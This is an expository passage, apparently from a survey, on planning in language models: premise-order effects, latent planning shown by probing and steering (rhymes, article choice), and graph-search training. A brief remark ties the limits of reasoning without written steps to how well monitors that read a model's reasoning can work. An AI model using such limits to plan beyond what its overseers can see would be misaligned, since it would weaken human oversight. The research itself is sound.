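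The small effect of reshuffling doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because Jiang and Zhai compared one random order with another and did not test a list that follows the line from front to back. Their question is also always about the first and last person in the line, so a model can answer it from a single statement about either of them, without following the chain.

Even at high effort, the answers were not always consistent. With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 answered 94.0% of the first versions correctly and 65.0% of the second versions. The second versions at this length also mixed the two kinds of wording differently, so length alone may not explain the drop.

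The order of the reasoning may matter less than the order of the premises. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost no accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, when the lines of reasoning supplied to them were completely shuffled. However, finished reasoning already contains the intermediate conclusions and sometimes the answer, which a model given only shuffled premises still has to derive.

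Another remedy is to train models on several versions of the same problem. Tao cites He and colleagues (2025), who improved models' reasoning by training them on logically equivalent orderings. Jiang and Zhai used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on batches with four versions of each problem, including reordered and reworded ones. The model earned one point for a correct answer and a bonus of up to a quarter of a point for agreeing with its answers to the other versions more often than chance. On 12 kinds of comparison absent from the training data, the model gave the same answer to both versions of a problem 83.5% of the time, up from 60.0%, and its accuracy on the first versions rose from 61.4% to 87.6%.

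The training problems had at most 128 people in line. On front-and-behind problems with 256 or more, the trained model's agreement between versions was no better than chance. Fine-tuning on correct answers, even with paired versions, barely improved accuracy on the front-and-behind comparison, which was not in the training data either.

Software can also sort the facts before the model reads them. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Yan and colleagues that links facts and rules in a graph, removes the irrelevant ones and puts the rest in a better order. They note that such methods need a separate design for each kind of task. Putting the facts in perfect proof order would also require knowing the proof in advance, but grouping related facts does not.

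Repeating the prompt is simpler. When the network processes the second copy of a fact, it can attend to every fact in the first copy, including those listed after it. This should help most when a model has to answer without written reasoning, since a model that writes out its reasoning can restate the facts itself.

### Order effects in planning

It is unclear how much of this applies to planning, because a plan has no exact equivalent of proof order. The initial facts all hold at once, and a plan reuses the same few actions, so there is often no single order of use to follow.

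Almost no tests directly measure how the order of facts affects planning. PlanBench includes one that reorders the goal facts, which Valmeekam and colleagues designed to check whether a model recognises the same goal in a different form. But the prompt first shows the problem with a correct plan, then repeats it with the reordered goal, so the model only needs to copy the plan. In the example in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, the goal is a single fact, so there is nothing to reorder. GPT-3 repeated the plan from the prompt, and this counted as a success.

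Other planning results are at most weak evidence that order matters. Gemini 3 Pro solved some large Blocksworld problems from scrambled lists of facts, but that result doesn't show whether sorted lists would have been easier. GPT-4o had difficulty planning backward through one-way networks, and most of that difficulty went away when Ren and colleagues reversed the connections and rewrote the list. Their change affected both the direction of planning and the layout of the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

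No one seems to have published the obvious experiment of giving current reasoning models the same planning problems with the initial facts or the goal facts in different orders. Reordering the goal facts may be more promising. In the three-block problem, a model that achieves the goal facts one at a time in the order listed needs six actions if the list runs from the bottom of the tower up, starting with "C on the table", but ten if it starts with "A on B". Both plans are valid, so the experiment would have to measure plan length as well as coverage.

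## Plans inside the network before any step is written

A language model that solves the three-block problem without written reasoning might start by taking C off A because the network has already worked out the rest of the plan, or only because C is in the way. The text is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the network to tell which reason applies.

Researchers call it *latent planning* when a language model represents a later part of its output before writing it, and this representation shapes the text leading up to that part. Nearly all the evidence concerns single words, such as the rhyming word at the end of a line of verse.

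### Information that is present and information that is used

At every position in the text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to extract a piece of information from these activations. If a probe can predict the last word of a line from the activations at the start of the line, those activations contain information about that word.

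If a probe can predict a model's later output from its internal activations, that doesn't by itself show that the network has a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but writing the series takes no planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about the future may also be present because it helps with the current word.

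To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what the model writes. They can set some activations to zero (*ablation*), shift them in a chosen direction (*steering*) or replace them with activations from another prompt (*activation patching*).

Hanna and Ameisen speak of latent planning only if an internal representation of a word or concept meets two conditions:

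- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later than the next token.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

"Backward" here means that the final word influences the words before it. This differs from the backward planning that Ren and colleagues tested, because the model still writes the words in their normal order.

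A network can represent a later word, and need that representation to write it, without choosing the words in between to lead to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and without this representation it might not write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it doesn't choose "is" to lead to "Austin".

### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

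One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model can continue with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, so a model that reliably gets the article right must have some information about the noun before writing it.

The researchers collected 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but a model can do this by always writing "a", as the two smallest did. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the largest model exceeded 80%.

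The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the knowledge they needed. In a similar test, a model reads that there were five dogs and four of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" because one dog remains. Some of the smaller models worked out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

To see how the larger models chose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that represent part of a model's computation as a large set of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". They activated other features, which made "an" more likely.

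As expected, "an" became less likely when the researchers set the noun's features to zero in cases that a model had got right, and much more likely when they multiplied the features by five in cases that it had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect before nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

The network might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would leave nothing to plan. This explanation is less plausible for "is 1", where the researchers found the same kind of mechanism. The features for "accountant" seem to promote "an" mostly through other features, since most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held all other features fixed.

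Both conditions are therefore met, although the planned word comes only one word after the next word. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had a weaker version of the mechanism, and far fewer of these features were active when the models chose the wrong article.

### Rhyming couplets

Researchers can use rhymes to test for longer plans, because the final word can influence a whole line. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

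Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and worded the rest of the line differently. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. This is evidence that the model plans forward, by considering rhymes in advance, and backward, by choosing earlier words that lead to the rhyme.

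In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder missed some of the features. They also chose their detailed examples from the successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

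Smaller models can write a couplet without this kind of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a later word and, when suppressed, removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No features met these criteria. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only when the model wrote that word, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

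The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which in Python requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. Of 60 programming tasks the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36.

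### Do other models prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they met the first condition.

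Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes did not clearly lead to the new rhyme. When given the original and the steered second lines with the last word of each removed, the steered model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line. Most of the time, the models seem to have started the second line without much of a plan, then looked back at the first line for the rhyme sound as they neared the end. In a few couplets, the larger models planned a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

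In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal among them. Their steering vector is the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, multiplied by 1.5. When they steered Gemma-2-9B from "-ing" towards "-ight", the ending "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light".

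They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word without steering. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for lines written with steering as for ordinary ones. This suggests that the model had written the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme.

Part of this effect may come from the topic of the poem. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so steering towards "-ight" may lead the model to write about light. A line about light could then easily end with "light", even if the model hadn't chosen that word in advance.

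Maar and colleagues also steered the models, at the end of a question, towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye". This changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. The choice between "a" and "an" doesn't depend on the topic, so this is better evidence of backward planning, but the planned word is again only one word beyond the next. The two studies therefore disagree less about short plans than about whether a rhyme shapes a whole line.

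### Where the rhyme information sits

A third study shows why a successful probe isn't enough. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families they tested, these probes did much better than probes at later positions in the line. On ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

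Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations of every layer at one position, over five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each.

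| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching at the last word effectively changes the word the model has to rhyme with. The model can look back at that word when it reaches the end of the next line, so the high numbers in the middle column can occur without a plan. Patching at the line break is a better test of planning because the line break contains no rhyme information of its own. Only Gemma-3 27B clearly relied on information stored there, although probes could also read the rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

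In Gemma-3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Patching only the path through these heads switched the rhyme in 57% of attempts. Replacing all the activations at the line break in a single layer switched it in 63% of attempts at the best layer.

This meets the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Ma and Rui did not test the second. At the line break, the model might store only a sound to rhyme with, rather than a chosen word like "rabbit". The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of lines.

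### How far ahead the information reaches

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Llama and Qwen models wrote series of random samples, and their activations contained much less information about samples far ahead than about the next few. Information about later samples increased as a model wrote more of the series, until a probe could predict nearly 80% of the variation in later tokens for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. This increase is weak evidence of planning, because a series that has settled into a pattern is easy to predict, like the even numbers in Hanna and Ameisen's example.

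The number of steps to the answer also matters when a model writes out its reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a model's early activations can predict the final answer to relatively simple tasks. For tasks that combine several steps, early activations were close to useless, and the exact answer could be read reliably only in the last one or two steps of the written reasoning. The models apparently had not worked out the answers to these tasks before they started writing.

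Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that need different amounts of foresight. They trained small models either to continue sentences from an artificial grammar or to find a path between two nodes in a network. For each prompt, they compressed all the activations up to the last layer into a single code $X$. They compressed the last-layer activations from which the model chose a later token into another code $Y$, and calculated the *mutual information* between the two:

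$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if the codes are unrelated, and larger the more one of them reveals about the other.

The mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens in the grammar task but stayed high in the path-finding task. For paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the activations on the prompt contained more information about the second of these nodes than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal, where there is less uncertainty about the right node.

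They also examined whether the models consider more than one solution, which they call *branch awareness*. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When a model had written one correct path, the researchers compared how much information its activations on the prompt held about the other correct path and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations held more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. Some models had the usual next-token training, while others had learned to predict several tokens at once.

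| Training | Path length | Unused path compared with decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 4 nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore retained information about a solution they did not use, though much less of it on the longer paths. But the researchers did not change any activations, so the experiments do not show whether this information affected the models' choices. A network could identify which nodes lie on a correct path without comparing the two paths or using the second one to choose.

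### How much fits without written reasoning

For each new token, a network can perform only as many steps in sequence as its layers allow. Kambhampati's group argued in 2024 that a system can't be reasoning in a principled way if it spends the same amount of time on every token. The fixed limit prevents a network from working out arbitrarily long plans before it writes the first word, but short ones are still possible. For instance, in small transformers trained to search graphs, successive layers can extend the search step by step.

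*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests this limit on star graphs, in which chains of nodes extend from a central node, as in the graph version of Blocksworld that Bohnet and colleagues used. Only one chain leads to the goal, and nothing near the centre shows which one, so the model has to trace a whole chain internally before it can choose the first node. With a few examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed at most seven steps. Models may manage more on ordinary problems, which often contain hints about the right direction. The result is still reassuring for people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, because long plans would have to appear in the text.

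Another measure of the limit is how long people take to do the same task. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, gave models easy maths problems to answer without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. This time had been doubling every nine months, a rate that would bring it to almost nine minutes by the end of 2026 if it continued. However, the human times are estimates made by Opus 4.5 itself, which Greenblatt asked to judge how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American school maths competition, would need.

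Several minutes of human work can involve a fair amount of computation, but that time can't be converted into a number of planning steps, because a network can recall results that a person has to derive and can do many calculations in parallel. A plan also has to be correct at every step, while a maths problem has a single answer.

### From a word to a sequence of actions

Choosing "rabbit" in advance is much simpler than planning even the three-block problem. Many different lines can end in "rabbit", and a slightly awkward word earlier in the line doesn't prevent the rhyme. In Blocksworld, every action changes which actions are possible next. A network that planned the whole sequence would need to represent the final tower and some record of the actions leading to it, or of the states they produce.

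Networks trained to play games provide some evidence of internal plans. Nainani and colleagues describe earlier work on the chess program Leela that detected good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Other researchers identified activations in a Sokoban-playing network that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. Researchers have also decoded intended actions from an agent in a grid world. But training on a single game may produce mechanisms that a general language model lacks.

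A convincing test for language models would start with a problem whose right first step depends on something several steps away. Suppose one chain in a star graph leads from the centre through nodes 3 and 7 to the goal, and another leads through 5 and 8 to a dead end, so the right first step is 3. If the network finds that step by tracing the chain back from the goal, it has to represent node 7 along the way. Researchers could replace that representation with one for node 8. The model should then start with 5, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

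Researchers could test for such a plan in Blocksworld by changing the network's representation of a subgoal, such as "B on C", before the model writes anything. If the network has planned the sequence, several of the early actions should change together, and a validator could check whether they form a valid plan for the new subgoal. The problems would have to be newly generated and disguised so that the model could not rely on a familiar opening. If only the final action changed, the experiment would show no more than the rhyme experiments already do.

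## What next-token training teaches about reaching a goal

To study how training could produce this kind of foresight, researchers often teach small models to find paths in a graph. A graph is a set of points, called *nodes*, and links between them, called *edges*. Each node stands for a state and each edge for an action, so a path from a start node to a target node is a plan. The three-block problem corresponds to a graph with 22 nodes, and its solution is a path of six edges.

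Path-finding leaves out part of planning because these experiments give the model the graph's edges, either in a complete list or one by one in training. In PDDL, a few rules describe an enormous graph, and the planner has to work out the edges from preconditions and effects. But path-finding lets researchers generate millions of problems, train a network on nothing else, and know exactly what it has seen.

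### Learning a map from example routes

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the usual type of network for language models) on routes through a single fixed graph. A training text such as "1 3 1 2 3" names the start, 1, and the target, 3, and then gives the route 1, 2, 3. The training data doesn't include a list of edges, so the network has to learn the graph from the routes. In the test, it has to write a valid route for a new pair of start and target.

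An ideal solver would ask two questions about each possible next node. Is there an edge to it from the current node? And can one get from there to the target? Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can store the answers to both in its weights. They then work out which answers training actually puts there. In a simplified network, the probability of choosing node $k$ next, with current node $i$ and target $t$, is

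$$p(k \mid i, t) = \frac{e^{M_{ik} + V_{tk}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il} + V_{tl}}}$$

The score $M_{ik}$ ends up high if a training route includes the step from $i$ to $k$, and $V_{tk}$ ends up high if a training route to $t$ includes $k$. For nodes and targets that appear in training, each update lowers the scores of combinations that never appear there.

Suppose the graph is a chain, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, and the training routes are 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4. A person could join them at node 3 to get from 1 to 4. The network at node 1, with target 4, has these scores to go on:

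| Possible next node | Step from 1 seen in training | Seen on a route to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

Nodes 2 and 4 each have one high score, so the network may well write 4 straight after 1, although there is no edge from 1 to 4. Node 3 doesn't count as seen on a route to 4 because that route started at 3, so the network never had to choose it. In a larger graph, a single training route that started at another node and went through 2 and 3 to 4 would solve the problem, since node 2 would then have two high scores.

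Wang and colleagues tested full transformers with up to six layers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. The networks did well overall if they were wide enough for the graph. Even with more layers, they usually did much worse on pairs of nodes that they could connect only by joining pieces of several training routes. The training objective causes this, because the network lowers its loss by matching the routes in the data, and inferring connections that are missing from the data doesn't lower it further.

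The network could at least detect that a jump from 1 to 4 is an error, because it has learned which edges exist. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses this by training models to write a special token after a step between two unconnected nodes. A program then discards the attempt and restarts from the original prompt. This made the models more reliable on graphs, mazes and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. But retrying can help only if some attempts succeed, and it doesn't teach the model to join routes.

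### The path-star problem

ALPINE's networks memorise one map. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, instead put a new graph in every prompt, so that a network has to learn a general method. Each graph is a path-star with arms of equal length, which start at the central node, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the edges in random order. With two arms, a problem might look like this:

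```
Edges:  9>3  1>8  5>9  2>6  1>5  8>2
Start:  1
Goal:   6
Path:   1 8 2 6
```

The problem is easy to solve backward. Only 2 leads to 6, only 8 leads to 2, and only 1 leads to 8. In next-token training, however, the network receives the correct path up to each node that it has to predict:

| Path so far | Next node | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Trace the arm back from the goal |
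| 1 8 | 2 | Look up the edge that starts with 8 |
| 1 8 2 | 6 | Look up the edge that starts with 2 |

Only the first row requires planning. The network soon learns to look up the next edge, and after that it learns nothing more from the later nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

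That leaves only the first node to provide information about how to choose an arm, and it provides little. To predict this node reliably, the network has to carry out every step of the backward search correctly. If it gets one step wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so training does not reward it for learning part of the method. With $C$ possible operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $C^l$ combinations, and the training signal barely distinguishes a nearly correct combination from a useless one.

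Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs each. On new graphs of the same shape, with five nodes on each path, the networks solved about 49% of problems with two arms, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten, which is about what they would get by picking an arm at random.

Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that arm to its end in at least 95% of cases with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even with 40 nodes. The networks therefore fail at the first step and then follow the chosen arm almost without error, whereas other long plans fail because errors accumulate along the way.

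A validator and a few retries would be enough to find the right arm out of five. But in a problem with ten such choices in a row, guessing at random would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

### Hiding, reversing and looking ahead

If the supplied path causes the failure, taking it away should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct nodes in the input with a meaningless symbol, so that the network had to work out the whole path from the graph. In another experiment they kept the usual training but reversed the path, so that the answer ran from the goal to the start. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

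| Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% | 49.2% |
| Hidden path | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reversed path | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Hiding the path makes training much harder. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graphs, and Mamba succeeded on none. Where training succeeded, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes closest to the goal first, which suggests it had found the backward method by itself. Reversing the path is more reliable, but whoever prepares the data has to know in advance that the problem is easier to solve starting from the goal.

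*Multi-token prediction* doesn't need this knowledge. At each position, the network predicts the next $k$ tokens from the same text, with a separate output for each:

$$-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_j(x_{t+j} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

With $k = 1$, this is ordinary next-token training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that, with 500,000 training examples, $k = 2$ was enough to raise accuracy on two-armed graphs from 50% to 100%. The network uses the extra outputs only in training. To write an answer, it uses just the first output and produces one token at a time.

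Predicting two tokens makes the cheat harder, but that can't be the only reason it helps. To test this, Huang and colleagues used trees that branch at every node before the end, so the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary next-token training now worked, and it improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training was still better in most settings.

The researchers proved how a simplified two-layer network learns the task with $k = 2$ in the smallest case, which has two arms and paths of three nodes. The first layer attends to the goal, and the second finds the node that points to it. The second output gives the first layer a separate training signal, whereas next-token training mixes the signals for the two layers. An eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms also attended backward from the goal.

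The gains on other tasks varied a lot. The table shows the accuracy on Countdown and on 3-SAT, a harder version of the 2-SAT puzzle with three alternatives in each constraint instead of two.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

Changing the training text can also work. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) inserted a later piece of the path, between two special markers, just before the first choice in half of the training examples. The inserted piece never contained the first node or the goal. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained this way solved all the problems with five arms, even when it wrote the path directly, without such a piece. After standard training, it solved 20%.

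On longer paths, with two arms and ten nodes, the model still did no better than chance (50%) when it wrote the path directly. It reached 91% when it first wrote its own subgoal between the markers, after training on pieces of the path that varied in length and position. A version trained on the same section of the path every time reached only 57%. In both cases the researchers decided where to insert the subgoal, which is easy in a star with one decision but much less obvious in ordinary text.

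Diffusion language models avoid the problem in another way, because they don't have to fill in missing tokens from left to right. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several diffusion models solved the five-armed version almost perfectly, while an ordinary model did no better than chance.

### Is next-token prediction really at fault?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure and then made the problem easier in various ways, using next-token training throughout. The table shows the percentage of 11 training runs that learned the task. Every path had five nodes.

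| Edges in the prompt | Start and goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | after the edges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | before the edges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each arm in order | after the edges | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Each arm in order | before the edges | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The cheat was available in every row, so it can't be enough to cause the failure. Frydenlund also trained networks to predict only the first node, which leaves nothing to copy, and they still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan had found the same, which fits their argument that the cheat does harm by removing the training signal that later nodes could provide. But this doesn't explain why the network needs that signal. Frydenlund argues that shuffling the edges destroys the structure of the arms, and that a network reading from left to right struggles to rebuild it.

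The success with ordered arms doesn't show that a network traces the path to the goal. When the list gives each arm's nodes in order and all arms have the same length, the first node on the goal's arm is always the same number of places before the goal. A network can find the goal in the list and copy the token at that distance. Frydenlund also found this result unsatisfying, because the ordering reveals so much of the structure.

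Models can also learn the task with shuffled edges if the arms are short enough. In *The Depth Ceiling*, a small transformer trained to predict only the first node learned to solve graphs whose arms had three nodes beyond the centre, but failed with four. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had four, just past this limit. After training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved graphs with five.

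Those two models failed completely when they trained on arms with six, seven or eight nodes. Yet models trained on five-node arms did better than chance on arms with up to eight, so their networks could evidently carry out a longer search than training could teach them directly. When the training text spelled out the backward search, models learned to solve graphs with 20 steps after 20 training updates. So next-token prediction works well when the text contains the intermediate steps, but has trouble when the network has to discover all of them from a single answer.

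### Search that spreads through the layers

Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems also helps. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a path to a goal in graphs of many shapes. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, so few examples require a longer search. The researchers therefore generated graphs in which the required search was equally likely to be short or long, up to 20 steps, and in which simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples solved nearly all new problems with up to 41 nodes.

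To find out how, the researchers altered the network's attention and inputs piece by piece and traced which changes affected the answer. They found that the network searches from all nodes at once. For each node, it stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for node 1 includes node 3 and the set for node 3 includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer, although the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

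ALPINE's networks failed to learn to join routes this way, but these experiments show that transformers can learn it. Here the prompt contains all the edges, and the network must combine them to solve the training problems.

But as the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero, in tests with eight layers and 14 runs per graph size. Larger networks did not learn the task more reliably. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to write out a search step by step. This needed only a few layers for graphs of any size, but it also became harder to learn as the graphs grew. A general search requires the network to keep track of where it has been and when to turn back. A star has only one path back from the goal, which may be why the written version in *The Depth Ceiling* was so easy to learn.

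### When training rewards a shortcut

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler question, whether any path connects two nodes. A graph's *diameter* is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can, with suitable weights, answer correctly on every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$.

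The 3 comes from the attention formula, which in this network multiplies three tables of connections. If each table covers connections of up to $r$ steps, the product covers up to $3r$ steps. The network starts with single edges, so it covers 3 steps after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. The limit is exact if no weights are negative, since a network with $L$ layers and any such weights gets some graph with a diameter of $3^L + 1$ wrong. In experiments, trained networks were reliable up to a distance of 9 with two layers and 27 with three, and unreliable beyond.

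Whether a network learns this method depends on its training data. Ye and colleagues first trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Nodes in such a chain are at most nine steps apart, so two layers should have been enough.

The networks had relied partly on how many edges each node has, instead of following edges. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges are usually connected, so this shortcut often gives the right answer. Training also rewarded the shortcut because the data included graphs with distances greater than nine, where the networks could still guess a connection from edge counts but couldn't find it by the proper method. When the researchers left those graphs out, the same kind of transformer learned to handle the two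 chains.

Removing too much didn't work either, because networks that trained only on graphs well below their limit failed on longer chains. A few graphs above the limit did no harm. The best training set therefore had problems up to the limit of what the network could solve, and few beyond it. This agrees with the other experiments, where networks failed to learn six-node arms from scratch but learned much longer searches when the data also included short ones.

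### How much of this applies to large models

Large language models probably have enough layers to plan further ahead than they do. The formula from Ye and colleagues implies that five layers are enough for 243 steps, yet GPT-5.4 managed only seven on star graphs without written reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes a simplified network that can attend to the whole graph at once. But the comparison fits the finding that networks can carry out longer searches than they discover in training.

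The path-star problem is much easier for a model that reasons in writing, because it can write down the path backward from the goal before answering. Gemini 3 Pro has solved far larger versions in the graphs that Bohnet and colleagues made from Blocksworld. Reinforcement learning also differs from next-token training because the model continues from its own steps instead of being given the correct ones. The 20% score is therefore a poor guide to how a current reasoning model plans.

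It is also unclear how often training on ordinary text causes the same failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects stories, because an author has to think of the resolution before writing the conflict that leads to it, while a model in training can infer the resolution from the conflict it has been given. They did not test this, and their largest transformer was GPT-2 Large. A star graph has a single hard decision and nothing easier to learn from first, whereas ordinary text also contains worked solutions, summaries that come before the details, and many cases that need only a word or two of foresight, such as "an" before "accountant".

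The experiments with shortcuts are more relevant to current models. Ye and colleagues' networks scored almost perfectly on new graphs like those they had trained on, and only graphs with a different structure exposed the shortcut. Newly generated Blocksworld problems prevent a model from recalling a stored plan, but if they all come from the same generator, the model could still score well by using a rule of thumb that suits those problems. A stricter test would include problems on which the likely rules of thumb give the wrong answer, as the two chains did for the rule of counting edges.

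## Training with a reward given only at the goal

The networks in the path-finding experiments learned from correct routes that researchers supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead. The simplest grading uses an *outcome reward*, which gives 1 for a valid plan, 0 for any other, and nothing for the steps along the way.

### One round of training

A common method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1. One round on a planning problem goes like this:

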